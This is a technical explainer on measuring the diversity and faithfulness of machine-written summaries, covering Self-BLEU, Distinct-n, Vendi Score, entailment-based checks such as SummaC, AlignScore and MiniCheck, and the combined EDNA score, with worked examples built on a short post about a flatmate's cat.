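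When two summaries copy the same source passage, they match word for word, which raises Self-BLEU. If they copy different passages, the score can be very low even though the model has written nothing of its own. When Narayan and colleagues applied their method to writing questions about a passage, Self-BLEU reached 62 to 75, which they attributed partly to the questions in that dataset being mostly extractive.

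Self-BLEU depends on so many choices that values from different papers are seldom comparable. Differences within one paper are more informative because only the model changes.

### Variety for one document and across documents

Shaib and colleagues applied Self-BLEU across documents, comparing summaries of different articles. They took one summary of each of 500 news articles from each of six language models. On CNN/DailyMail the scores ran from 0 to about 0.05, since summaries of unrelated articles naturally have few phrases in common. The per-document scores that Narayan and colleagues report for the same dataset run from 0.27 to 0.63 on the same scale.

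A summariser can have one kind of variety without the other. If it always gives the same summary of the cat post, but a suitably different one for every other post, its summaries vary across documents but not for a single document. Another summariser may open every summary with "The poster is asking for advice about". What follows may vary a good deal, but someone who reads many of the summaries will notice the formula.

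A diversity measure that pools all of a system's summaries can be misleading about how varied they are for a given article, because it also rises when the system uses different words about different articles. In *Focus Attention*, Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021) drew ten summaries of each XSum article from two systems. The first system produced 1.61 different summaries per article on average and the second produced 2.77. Yet over all the summaries, 44% of the first system's three-word sequences were distinct, against 34% of the second's.

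### Other measures of variety

**Distinct-n** pools a set of texts and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams. For single words, S1 and S4 together have 15 different words out of 28, or 0.54, and S2 and S4 have 21 out of 26, or 0.81. A higher score means more variety, so Distinct-n agrees with Self-BLEU that S1 and S4 are the more uniform pair. Unlike Self-BLEU, it also registers repetition within a single summary. If one summary says "her cat" four times and the others say it once, Distinct-n falls, but clipping lowers that summary's BLEU, so the set looks more varied by Self-BLEU. Distinct-n also takes little computation on large collections, whereas the number of comparisons in Self-BLEU grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out.

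Distinct-n penalises length, because the more a person or a model writes, the more often words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this with **expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)**. They divide the number of different tokens, *N*, by the number one would expect from drawing the same total, *C*, at random from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely tokens:

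$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The correction matters for large collections. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size of BERT's, a random draw of 30,522 tokens would contain about 19,300 different ones. For five summaries of 40 tokens each, the expected number is about 199 out of 200, so EAD is almost the same as Distinct-1 and most of the penalty for length remains.

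**Self-BERTScore**, which Narayan and colleagues proposed, averages BERTScore over all pairs of summaries of a document. It detects paraphrase, so S2 and S4 should score as fairly similar. Like BERTScore, it has a narrow range and is weak at detecting small words that reverse the meaning. When Shaib and colleagues computed a version of it across documents, it barely differed between human and machine text.

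**Embedding distance** uses a model such as Sentence-BERT to produce one vector for each whole summary, instead of one for each token. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of summaries. It should place S3, which is about the landlord, further from the other summaries than they are from one another. In practice, embedding distance can differ greatly from measures of wording. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that further training of the Olmo 3 models lowered embedding distance while EAD held steady or rose.

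The **Vendi Score** estimates how many really different texts a set contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe it as an effective number: a set with a score of 3 is as diverse as three completely dissimilar texts. To compute it for *n* summaries, put all their pairwise similarities in an *n*-by-*n* table, divide by *n*, and find the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ*ₙ*. These are never negative, they add up to one, and they show how evenly the set spreads over independent directions. Then:

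$$\text{VS}=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi Score is 1 if all the summaries are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. It can distinguish sets of summaries that have the same average distance. Suppose four summaries form two identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other. The average distance is 4/6, or 0.67, and the Vendi Score is 2. If each of the four is instead at a distance of 0.67 from every other, the average distance is still 0.67, but the Vendi Score is 3.5.

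None of these measures reliably separates "not" from "now". Self-Entailment, a measure of whether summaries imply one another, is an attempt to do so.

### Tests against human judgement

For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant ran two tests on three tasks: ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt. In the first test, a model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and a good measure should rise with temperature. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five responses with different content, then rephrased one of their responses five times, and a good measure should tell the two kinds of set apart. Other workers rated the sets for diversity. These are the Spearman correlations, for the three tasks in that order:

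| Measure | With temperature | With variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| BERTScore between responses | 0.69, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT similarity | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature better than people did, but was much worse than people at detecting variety of content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. Some of the change is damage, as in one story ending generated at a temperature of 1.1, "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Tevet and Berant did not report results for Self-BLEU, but another measure of n-gram overlap did about as badly as Distinct-n on content, with correlations of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.36.

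Narayan and colleagues got a much more favourable result for Self-BLEU on summaries. Annotators saw pairs of XSum summaries without the article and graded them from identical to diverse, with three ratings for each pair. One minus Self-BLEU correlated at 0.88 with these grades, and one minus Self-BERTScore at 0.87. Annotators were instructed to count summaries with the same meaning as identical, so the grades measured differences in content.

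The choice of texts most likely explains the gap. Tevet and Berant deliberately collected sets in which the wording varied but the content did not. Narayan and colleagues compared decoding methods, some of which often repeated themselves: one averaged only 2.6 different summaries in five attempts. Any measure and any annotator would rate identical summaries as uniform. The 0.88 is therefore good evidence that Self-BLEU can rank decoding methods that differ this much, but weak evidence that it could detect a summariser that had learned to express the same content in many different words.

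Liu and colleagues tested EAD on ten methods for generating dialogue by comparing its scores with crowdworkers' ratings of sets of 15 responses. The Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for Distinct-1 on one dataset, and 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for Distinct-1 on the other. Ten methods is a small sample, and the researchers dropped workers whose scores agreed too little with the average, so the remaining ratings overstate how much the workers agreed.

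Two studies from 2026 raise doubts about measures based on embeddings. In one of them, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures without human ratings. They built series of datasets, each of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, that differed in one known respect, such as covering 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics, and checked whether the measures put them in the right order. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did poorly enough that they advise against it. The Vendi Score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, had 0.88. The results depended partly on the embedding model. The ranking of measures may not apply to five summaries of one document, which are a much smaller and more uniform set than 10,000 sentences on scattered topics.

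Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half of them by language models. EAD and the embedding distance between a story's sentences both correlated weakly and negatively with rated creativity. The result concerns variety within one text, and creativity is not the same as diversity, but it counts against treating a varied vocabulary as good in itself.

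### Whether variety in summaries is worth having

Tevet and Berant left summarisation out of their tests because diversity is "not necessarily desired" in that task. On this view, a rise in Self-BLEU after training might only mean that the model has stopped producing worse alternatives.

Aralikatte and colleagues start from the opposite observation, that a document can have several equally good summaries. The cat post is an example, since S3 and S4 are both useful but report different facts. They blame the low diversity of current models partly on training data with only one reference summary per document. But this is an argument for varied content, which Self-BLEU does not measure. Random sampling can add variety, but it can also make summaries less faithful. When Aralikatte and colleagues switched one summariser from beam search to nucleus sampling, nearly all of its ten summaries per article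 were different, but a classifier's estimate of how well the article supported them fell from 44% to 23%.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build the quality of the outputs into the measure of diversity itself. For prose, they multiply the difference between two outputs by the quality of each:

$$d(a,b)=V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1-\text{Sim}(a,b)\big)$$

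A language model judges both quality (*V*) and similarity of content (Sim) on a scale from 0 to 1. If *V* stood for faithfulness, any pair that included S1 would score 0. If the judge put the similarity of S2 and S4 at 0.9 and that of S3 and S4 at 0.2, those pairs would score 0.1 and 0.8. Shypula and colleagues tested the idea on programs and short stories, but not on summaries. In those tests, preference-tuned models did better on this measure than models with only supervised fine-tuning.

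## Faithfulness, measured by entailment

Measures of faithfulness compare a summary with its source document, which ROUGE, BERTScore and Self-BLEU normally do not. Many faithfulness measures are based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another.

### Premise, hypothesis and label

Researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis, and give each pair one of three labels. The label is entailment if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. A classifier trained on labelled pairs outputs a probability for each label, and the three add up to one.

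To check a summary, researchers use the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The probability of entailment is then the score. These are hand-written labels for the cat summaries, with the guess about Dana's job as a fifth case:

| Summary | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S1 ("has now paid") | Contradiction | The post says Dana has sent nothing |
| S2 ("dumped her cat here") | Entailment | Dana left the cat and has sent nothing |
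| S3 (the landlord's deadline) | Entailment | The landlord says the cat must go by Friday |
| S4 ("has not paid") | Entailment | Dana left the cat and has sent nothing |
| "My flatmate lost her job and left me her cat" | Neutral | The post doesn't mention a job |

Two of these labels are debatable, though most readers would accept both summaries. "Dumped" is harsher than "left", and Dana could have paid a pet shop directly, which would make S4 false.

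S1 contradicts the post, while the sentence about the job adds something the post neither states nor rules out. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, call the first kind of sentence "contradicting" and the second "fabricated", and match them to the contradiction and neutral labels respectively. Additions can be much more common than contradictions. For the best of the four systems in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, annotators found unsupported additions in 64.1% of XSum summaries and misrepresented source material in 16.9%. Over 90% of that system's hallucinations were false as well as unsupported.

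The probability of entailment should be low for both errors, so it doesn't show which one occurred. This matters to someone correcting the summary, but it matters little for detecting errors. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tried adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities to their measure, and its accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +1.0 percentage points.

### SummaC and the choice of sentences

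Early attempts to use NLI on summaries worked poorly. One off-the-shelf classifier, given whole documents, distinguished consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in length, because NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, while the premise here was an entire article. In pilot experiments, the classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

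SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair. In the paper's main example, the document has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of them unsupported. The entailment probabilities form a matrix, with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
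| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zero-shot variant, which needs no training of its own, keeps the highest number in each column. This is the score from the document sentence that best supports that summary sentence. With *E_ij* standing for the number in row *i* and column *j*, the score is the average of these maxima over the *N* summary sentences:

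$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

The three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. When Laban and colleagues gave a classifier the whole document and whole summary at once, it assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, so the unsupported sentence had hardly any effect.

A single high probability may be a fluke, so the convolutional variant uses the whole column. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 50 equal ranges and counts how many of the column's probabilities fall into each. With only five ranges, the first column would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small layer multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results to give each summary sentence one score. The program then averages these scores. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 artificial examples, in which a program had either reworded sentences harmlessly or changed their meaning,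 for instance by negating them.

The entailment measures were tested in 2021 on six sets of news summaries that people had already checked for faithfulness. Scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gets 50%. A classifier applied to whole documents scored 61.3%, the zero-shot variant 72.1% and the convolutional variant 74.4%. The best rival method scored 69.4%.

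Part of the advantage of splitting the text depended on the classifier. With a classifier trained only on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, the zero-shot variant scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With one trained on MNLI and another dataset, it scored 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs. Splitting mainly helped classifiers that had seen too few long premises in training.

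It can also give low scores to faithful summaries that draw on more than one sentence. No single sentence of the cat post entails S4, because the first sentence leaves out the money and the second doesn't say that Dana left the cat. The same is true of S2, and S3 needs the first sentence to establish that the cat is Dana's. On a strict reading, SummaC should give all three faithful summaries low scores, like the false S1. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem and tried blocks of two document sentences, which raised the convolutional variant's accuracy from 74.4% to 74.7%.

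### Other ways to compare a summary with its source

Question-answering measures test whether the document and the summary give the same answers to questions written from the summary. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) hide a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and have one model write a question to which the hidden words are the answer. Another model answers the question from the document, and the score is the word overlap between its answer and the hidden words, averaged over all the questions. For S3, the first model might write "Who wants Dana's cat gone by Friday?", and the answer in both the summary and the document is the landlord.

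S1 could pass this test. The post contains all of S1's noun phrases ("my flatmate", "her cat", "me" and "its food"). The error is in "now paid", which is not a noun phrase, so no question would have it as its answer. A question such as "What has my flatmate now paid for?" should have no answer in the post, but the answering model might still return "its food". When Durmus and colleagues checked 100 question-and-answer pairs by hand, the answering model behaved correctly on 78% of them, and one of its common mistakes was to answer a question that had no answer.

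Studies disagree about whether question answering or entailment is the better measure of faithfulness. On XSum summaries, Durmus and colleagues found a Spearman correlation with human judgements of 0.21 for their question-answering measure and −0.04 for an entailment classifier. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* reported 0.04 for question answering and 0.43 for entailment. The two studies used different models for both methods. The entailment classifier in the second study was a fine-tuned BERT, and Laban and colleagues found that older kinds of classifier transferred poorly to summaries. The low result for question answering may come from questions written about invented content. For example, one summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", and the question generated from it was what type of mine had collapsed. The article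 gave the right answer, "coal", although annotators had marked part of the summary as hallucinated.

AlignScore (2023) keeps SummaC's maximum and average but uses larger pieces of the document and a classifier trained on a wider range of tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It estimates the probability that each chunk supports each sentence, takes the highest probability for each sentence, and averages these values. The seven training tasks included NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection. The whole cat post fits into one chunk, so the classifier can combine the facts needed to support S4.

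*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a classifier to combine facts. Its developers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a claim only when taken together. For the claim "Dana owns the cat", the pair might be "The cat is called Miso" and "Dana adopted Miso in 2020". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another missing one of them, so only the first document supported the claim. A model trained on such examples can't succeed just by finding a sentence that resembles the claim. MiniCheck outputs the probability that the document supports a summary sentence, and by default treats the sentence as supported if that probability is above 0.5.

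*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people have checked claims against documents. The datasets include summaries of news, interviews and meetings, and answers from search engines. In 2024, balanced accuracy was 66.5% for QAFactEval, a refined question-answering measure, 67.9% for zero-shot SummaC, 70.4% for AlignScore, 74.7% for the best MiniCheck model and 75.3% for GPT-4. Convolutional SummaC, the leader in 2021, got 62.1%, perhaps partly because Laban and colleagues had tuned the pass mark for each dataset, which wasn't done here. Lamsiyah and colleagues still call question-answering measures the most effective for this task, but these figures don't support that.

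Researchers also use LLM judges to look for unsupported content. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason and quote the first unsupported passage in each summary, and counted the summary as hallucinated if the model quoted one. An LLM judge needs no special training and can point to the error, but it costs more. Running the roughly 13,000 test items of LLM-AggreFact through GPT-4 cost $107, against an estimated $0.24 for the best MiniCheck model.

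### Which detectors lead now

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, compared specialised detectors with large language models on twelve datasets: eleven from a later, cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, and HoVer, which requires several steps of reasoning. Their own detector, FaithLens, is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters that explains each verdict. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding faithful claims and the F1 for finding unfaithful ones, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

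| Detector | All twelve datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 91.4 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 77.8 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 76.5 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well overall, but FaithLens cost about $0.10 for 1,200 items and GPT-5.2 cost $15.30. Scores varied widely between datasets. A detector that labelled every summary faithful would score just under 50 if nearly all of them were, and AlignScore scored lower than that on CNN/DailyMail. XSum, whose summaries reword the article most heavily, was among the hardest datasets for each of the top three detectors.

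More recent language models vary widely as detectors, so a large new model isn't necessarily a good one. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which covers hallucination in general, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.9% accuracy on one English test set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 72.1% and GPT-5.4 71.3%.

These rankings depend on unreliable human labels. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then scored each summary by its lowest verdict, as the definition requires, and by the average. The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had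 flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

If annotators tolerate an error in a mostly correct summary, a detector that averages over sentences, as SummaC and AlignScore do, will agree with them more than a stricter one. It would then rank higher because the annotators were lenient.

Atasoy and colleagues reached a similar view of the labels. Their two model judges were 86% to 89% accurate on two sets of news summaries. Calling every summary faithful would have scored 81.6% on SummEval, so the judges' accuracy there is less impressive than it looks. But when both judges disagreed with the original label, two human reviewers sided with the judges 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and saw the models' reasons, which may have swayed them.

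### Where detectors still fail

Small words that reverse the meaning are one source of error. Twelve of the fourteen words in S1 also appear in the cat post, compared with six of the twelve in S2. A classifier that used shared words as a shortcut would therefore prefer S1, the false summary. Durmus and colleagues attribute some failures of older entailment models to this shortcut. In one of their examples, a model gave a 73% probability that a source describing "considerable pressure" on staff at a Wrexham hospital entailed the claim that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate". *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) likewise notes that NLI detectors can miss hallucinations that stay on the document's topic.

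Faithfulness is harder to measure for long documents. Classifiers handle long premises less reliably, and splitting the text creates more chances of a false match. Suppose an unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of wrongly getting a high entailment score, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is about 3% in a three-sentence post but 39% in a 50-sentence article, and one is enough to give an invented summary sentence a high maximum score. Splitting also separates facts that belong together. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a newer method, INFUSE, which tries to avoid the problems of both long premises and splitting by adding source sentences one at a time until it has just enough context for each summary sentence.

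There is little direct evidence on how well entailment measures work on Reddit posts. All six SummaC datasets come from news, and the summaries in LLM-AggreFact come from news, interviews and meetings. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the shift from news to dialogue among the weaknesses of entailment measures. Posts also differ from news because posters write "me" where a summary may say "the poster", and they may be sarcastic, as in "great, so now I own a cat". The best current detectors do about as well on meetings as on news, which suggests that informal language does not seriously hinder them. An older classifier trained on captions or edited prose is a riskier choice.

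Detectors can also mark a harmless inference as an error. Suppose a summary of the cat post said "The cat needs a new home by Friday." The post doesn't say this, but it follows if one knows that a pet which has to leave one home needs another. Ding and colleagues put such claims in a separate category, "out-dependent", because they follow from the document only with outside knowledge. In one of their examples, the article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters six times. To see that these match, a reader has to know that the green jacket is the prize for winning the Masters.

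Two annotators labelled 2,044 summary sentences this way. About 9% were out-dependent on average across the models that wrote them, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinated. Harmless inferences may therefore be as common as real errors in a strong summariser's output, and a strict entailment score penalises both. The out-dependent category lets people report the two separately, but the detectors that Ding and colleagues tested had particular trouble recognising it.

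A faithful summary is not necessarily true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), whose tests include biomedical texts, warns that a high score could create a false sense of security.

### Copying, and the case for a second measure

Even a perfect entailment detector would give the highest score to a sentence copied from the document, so *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* recommends pairing entailment with ROUGE. For example, a summary that copied "My landlord says the cat must go by Friday" from the document would score close to 1 on SummaC. A classifier that relies on shared words favours copying even more.

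Leaving sentences out can also raise the score. In the SummaC example, deleting the unsupported third sentence raises it from 0.67 to 0.985. That deletion improves the summary, but a summariser could also raise its average by leaving out true sentences that the classifier scores low. *TrueBrief* (2026), a study of small summarising models, found that faithfulness scores fell as responses got longer.

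An experiment in the 2020 paper shows what happens when developers choose summaries by entailment. For each of 500 XSum articles, the researchers had summaries from four systems and kept the one with the highest probability of entailment. They compared the result with BERTS2S, the best single system:

| Selection | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always BERTS2S | 38.42 | 31.27 | 26.9% |
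| Highest entailment | 35.93 | 28.87 | 31.5% |
| Highest entailment, after fine-tuning the classifier on human judgements of faithfulness | 37.31 | 30.12 | 31.7% |

Faithfulness rose, but similarity to the reference fell. Much of the fall was predictable, because the other three systems had ROUGE-1 scores between 30.0 and 32.3, and picking at random among all four would have averaged 32.9. The better classifier recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE-1 without reducing faithfulness, so some of the loss came from the first classifier's poor choices rather than from a conflict between the two qualities.

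A similar trade-off appears with newer models. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, generated several summaries of each document, split them into sentences, and assembled a new summary from sentences that were relevant, well supported and not repetitive. With Llama-3-8B on Multi-News, where each source is a set of articles, the MiniCheck score rose from 60 to 83 and AlignScore from 59 to 73, while ROUGE and BERTScore fell. Some of the rise is unsurprising, because the selection used an estimate of factual support. Despite the lower ROUGE scores, people in a blind comparison rated the selected summaries higher for relevance and consistency, and only slightly lower for coherence.

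Durmus and colleagues also recommend measuring content and faithfulness separately, because they found no significant correlation on XSum between ROUGE against the reference and human judgements of faithfulness. *TrueBrief* instead averages a faithfulness score with an LLM judge's rating of completeness.

Averaging entailment with ROUGE-L can hide which metric caused a bad ranking. If the cat summaries have ideal entailment scores, 0 for S1 and 1 for the rest, and these are averaged with their ROUGE-L scores against the poster's own summary, the false S1 falls to 0.47, correctly below the faithful S2 at 0.69. But the post's first sentence, copied whole, scores 0.76, above S2, even though S2 also mentions the unpaid food. With the two scores side by side, a developer can at least see that the copied sentence ranks higher because of ROUGE-L, since both summaries score 1 for entailment.

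Developers can also measure copying directly, as Durmus and colleagues did by counting the share of each summary's three-word sequences that did not appear in the source. This share is zero for a copied sentence. Across the systems they studied, summaries that reworded more were also more often unfaithful, so a gain in faithfulness might come only from extra copying. A developer could rule that out by checking that this share had not fallen. Durmus and colleagues still recommend using people for the final evaluation, although *Averaging Bias* suggests asking them about one sentence at a time. EDNA also combines entailment with a second measure, but it uses diversity of content rather than relevance.

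## EDNA, a single score for faithfulness and diversity

Narayan and colleagues designed EDNA ("Evaluating Diversity aNd fAithfulness") to score a whole set of summaries. It uses entailment to measure both.

### How to calculate EDNA

Researchers first sample several summaries of one document. They run an entailment classifier on the document paired with each summary, and the average probability of entailment, *E*, stands for faithfulness. They then run the classifier on the summaries paired with each other. The average probability that one summary entails another is called Self-Entailment, *S*. A high *S* means that the summaries repeat the same content, so 1 − *S* stands for diversity. EDNA is the harmonic mean of the two:

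$$\text{EDNA}=\frac{2E(1-S)}{E+(1-S)}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. If *E* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, EDNA is 0.96/1.4, or 0.69.

Narayan and colleagues took both parts from one classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI (MNLI). They reasoned that two scores between 0 and 1 are more likely to balance each other when combined if they come from the same model. This is a sensible precaution, but on XSum the classification is harder for *E*, which compares a sentence with a whole article, than for *S*, which compares two sentences, as in the classifier's training.

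The EDNA paper describes *E* as the probability that the summary entails the document, but faithfulness requires the document to entail the summary. The cat post entails S4, but S4 does not entail the post because it leaves out the landlord. Almost any summary leaves something out, so it would fail a test of whether it entails the document. The wording probably comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, whose measure the EDNA paper adopts. That paper states in one place that a summary should ideally entail its document, but elsewhere it selects summaries by the probability that the document entails them. The calculations here use the probability that the document entails the summary.

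The order of the texts matters for *S* too. S4 entails "My flatmate left her cat with me", but the shorter sentence does not entail S4. Both are faithful, so *E* is 1. *S* is 1 if a program tests whether S4 entails the shorter sentence, 0 if it tests the reverse, and 0.5 if it averages the two. EDNA is then 0, 1 or 0.67, respectively.

### Contradiction counts as diversity

These are the scores for some sets of cat summaries if a perfect classifier gives every pair either 0 or 1:

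| Set | *E* | *S* | EDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 and S2 (both true, same news) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S2 and S3 (both true, different news) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S1 and S3 (S1 false, different news) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| S4 and S1 (S1 false, contradicts S4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| S2, S3 and S4 (all true) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| S1, S2 and S3 (S1 false) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 |

S2 and S3 deserve their perfect score, since together they cover the unpaid food and the deadline. But S4 and S2, two accurate accounts of the same event, get the lowest possible score, and replacing S2 with the false S1 raises it to 0.67. In the sets of three, replacing the true S4 with S1 does not change the score, because the loss in faithfulness exactly cancels the gain from removing a repetition.

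S1 helps because Self-Entailment checks only whether one summary entails another. Any pair without entailment counts as fully diverse, whether the summaries cover different facts or contradict each other. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) measured the diversity of chatbot replies by adding one point for each contradictory pair, adding nothing for each neutral pair, and subtracting one for each entailed pair. In conversation, "I don't agree" and "You are right" can both be good replies to the same remark, but two contradictory summaries of a consistent document cannot both be faithful.

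Stasaski and Hearst's tests give some support to counting entailed pairs. On the sets of replies that crowdworkers wrote for Tevet and Berant, the number of entailed pairs had a Spearman correlation of −0.65 with human ratings of diversity, about as strong as the 0.63 for the full measure. However, a version of the measure that treated neutral pairs like contradictions reached only 0.40. For sets of equal size, this version's score depends only on the number of entailed pairs, so it should also have reached 0.65, and the mismatch makes the −0.65 less certain.

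Because EDNA gives low scores to summaries that agree with one another, it can also penalise relevance. If a summariser learns to report the same main point as the reference every time, its summaries will increasingly entail one another, and EDNA will fall even if all of them remain faithful. At temperature zero the summaries are identical, so *S* is about 1 and EDNA about 0, however good the summary is.

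A fall in EDNA also doesn't show whether the summaries contain more errors or repeat each other more. If *E* and 1 − *S* are both 0.8, EDNA is 0.80, and lowering either one to 0.6 reduces EDNA to 0.69.

### Composition sampling and the experiment behind EDNA

Narayan and colleagues introduced EDNA to test composition sampling, their method for producing varied summaries. Nucleus sampling draws every token at random, so one bad draw in the middle of a name can make a summary false. Composition sampling uses FROST, a summariser that writes an entity chain (a list of the names, dates and numbers to mention) before it writes the summary. It draws only the chain at random, by nucleus sampling, and then uses beam search to find the most probable summary for that chain. Before FROST writes the summary, the constrained version also deletes from the chain any entity that does not appear in the document.

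They compared this with nucleus sampling and with focus sampling, which Aralikatte and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Focus sampling limits the vocabulary to 10,000 tokens, drawn according to a model's estimates of how relevant each token is to the document, plus the most common function words. Beam search then generates a summary using only these tokens.

Aralikatte and colleagues found that focus sampling was more faithful than nucleus sampling but lost most of its variety. With one of their models on XSum, the average entailment probability was 45% with beam search, 34% with focus sampling and 23% with nucleus sampling. Combining focus and nucleus sampling restored the variety, but the entailment probability was only 25%.

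For the EDNA experiment, Narayan and colleagues chose 50 documents each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They deliberately picked hard ones, whose reference summaries mention at least one entity that the document does not. Each method produced five summaries per document. Annotators read the document and rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 4. The diversity ratings, for XSum only, run from 1 (identical) to 4 (diverse). PEGASUS in the table is a summariser that writes no entity chain:

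| Method | *E* | *S* | EDNA | Rated faithfulness | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | | | |
| Focus sampling | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| Nucleus, PEGASUS | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 3.11 |
| Nucleus, FROST | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.11 | 3.08 |
| Composition | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.37 | 2.73 |
| Constrained composition | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | |
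| Nucleus, PEGASUS | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 3.08 | – |
| Nucleus, FROST | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 3.08 | – |
| Composition | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 3.45 | – |
| Constrained composition | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 3.89 | – |

Constrained composition had the highest EDNA on both datasets. Annotators also rated its summaries almost as faithful as those from constrained FROST with beam search alone, which scored 2.78 on XSum and 3.94 on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, though, its summaries were less diverse than those from every other method except focus sampling, by both Self-Entailment and human rating.

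Focus sampling did badly on both faithfulness and diversity here. All five of its summaries of one football story misspelled the club Walsall as "Welsall", probably because its limited vocabulary lacked the word pieces needed to spell the name.

On XSum, nucleus sampling with PEGASUS and unconstrained composition both had an EDNA score of 0.30, but people rated the composition summaries as more faithful and less diverse, and both differences were statistically significant. A developer choosing between these methods would need to compare their faithfulness and diversity separately.

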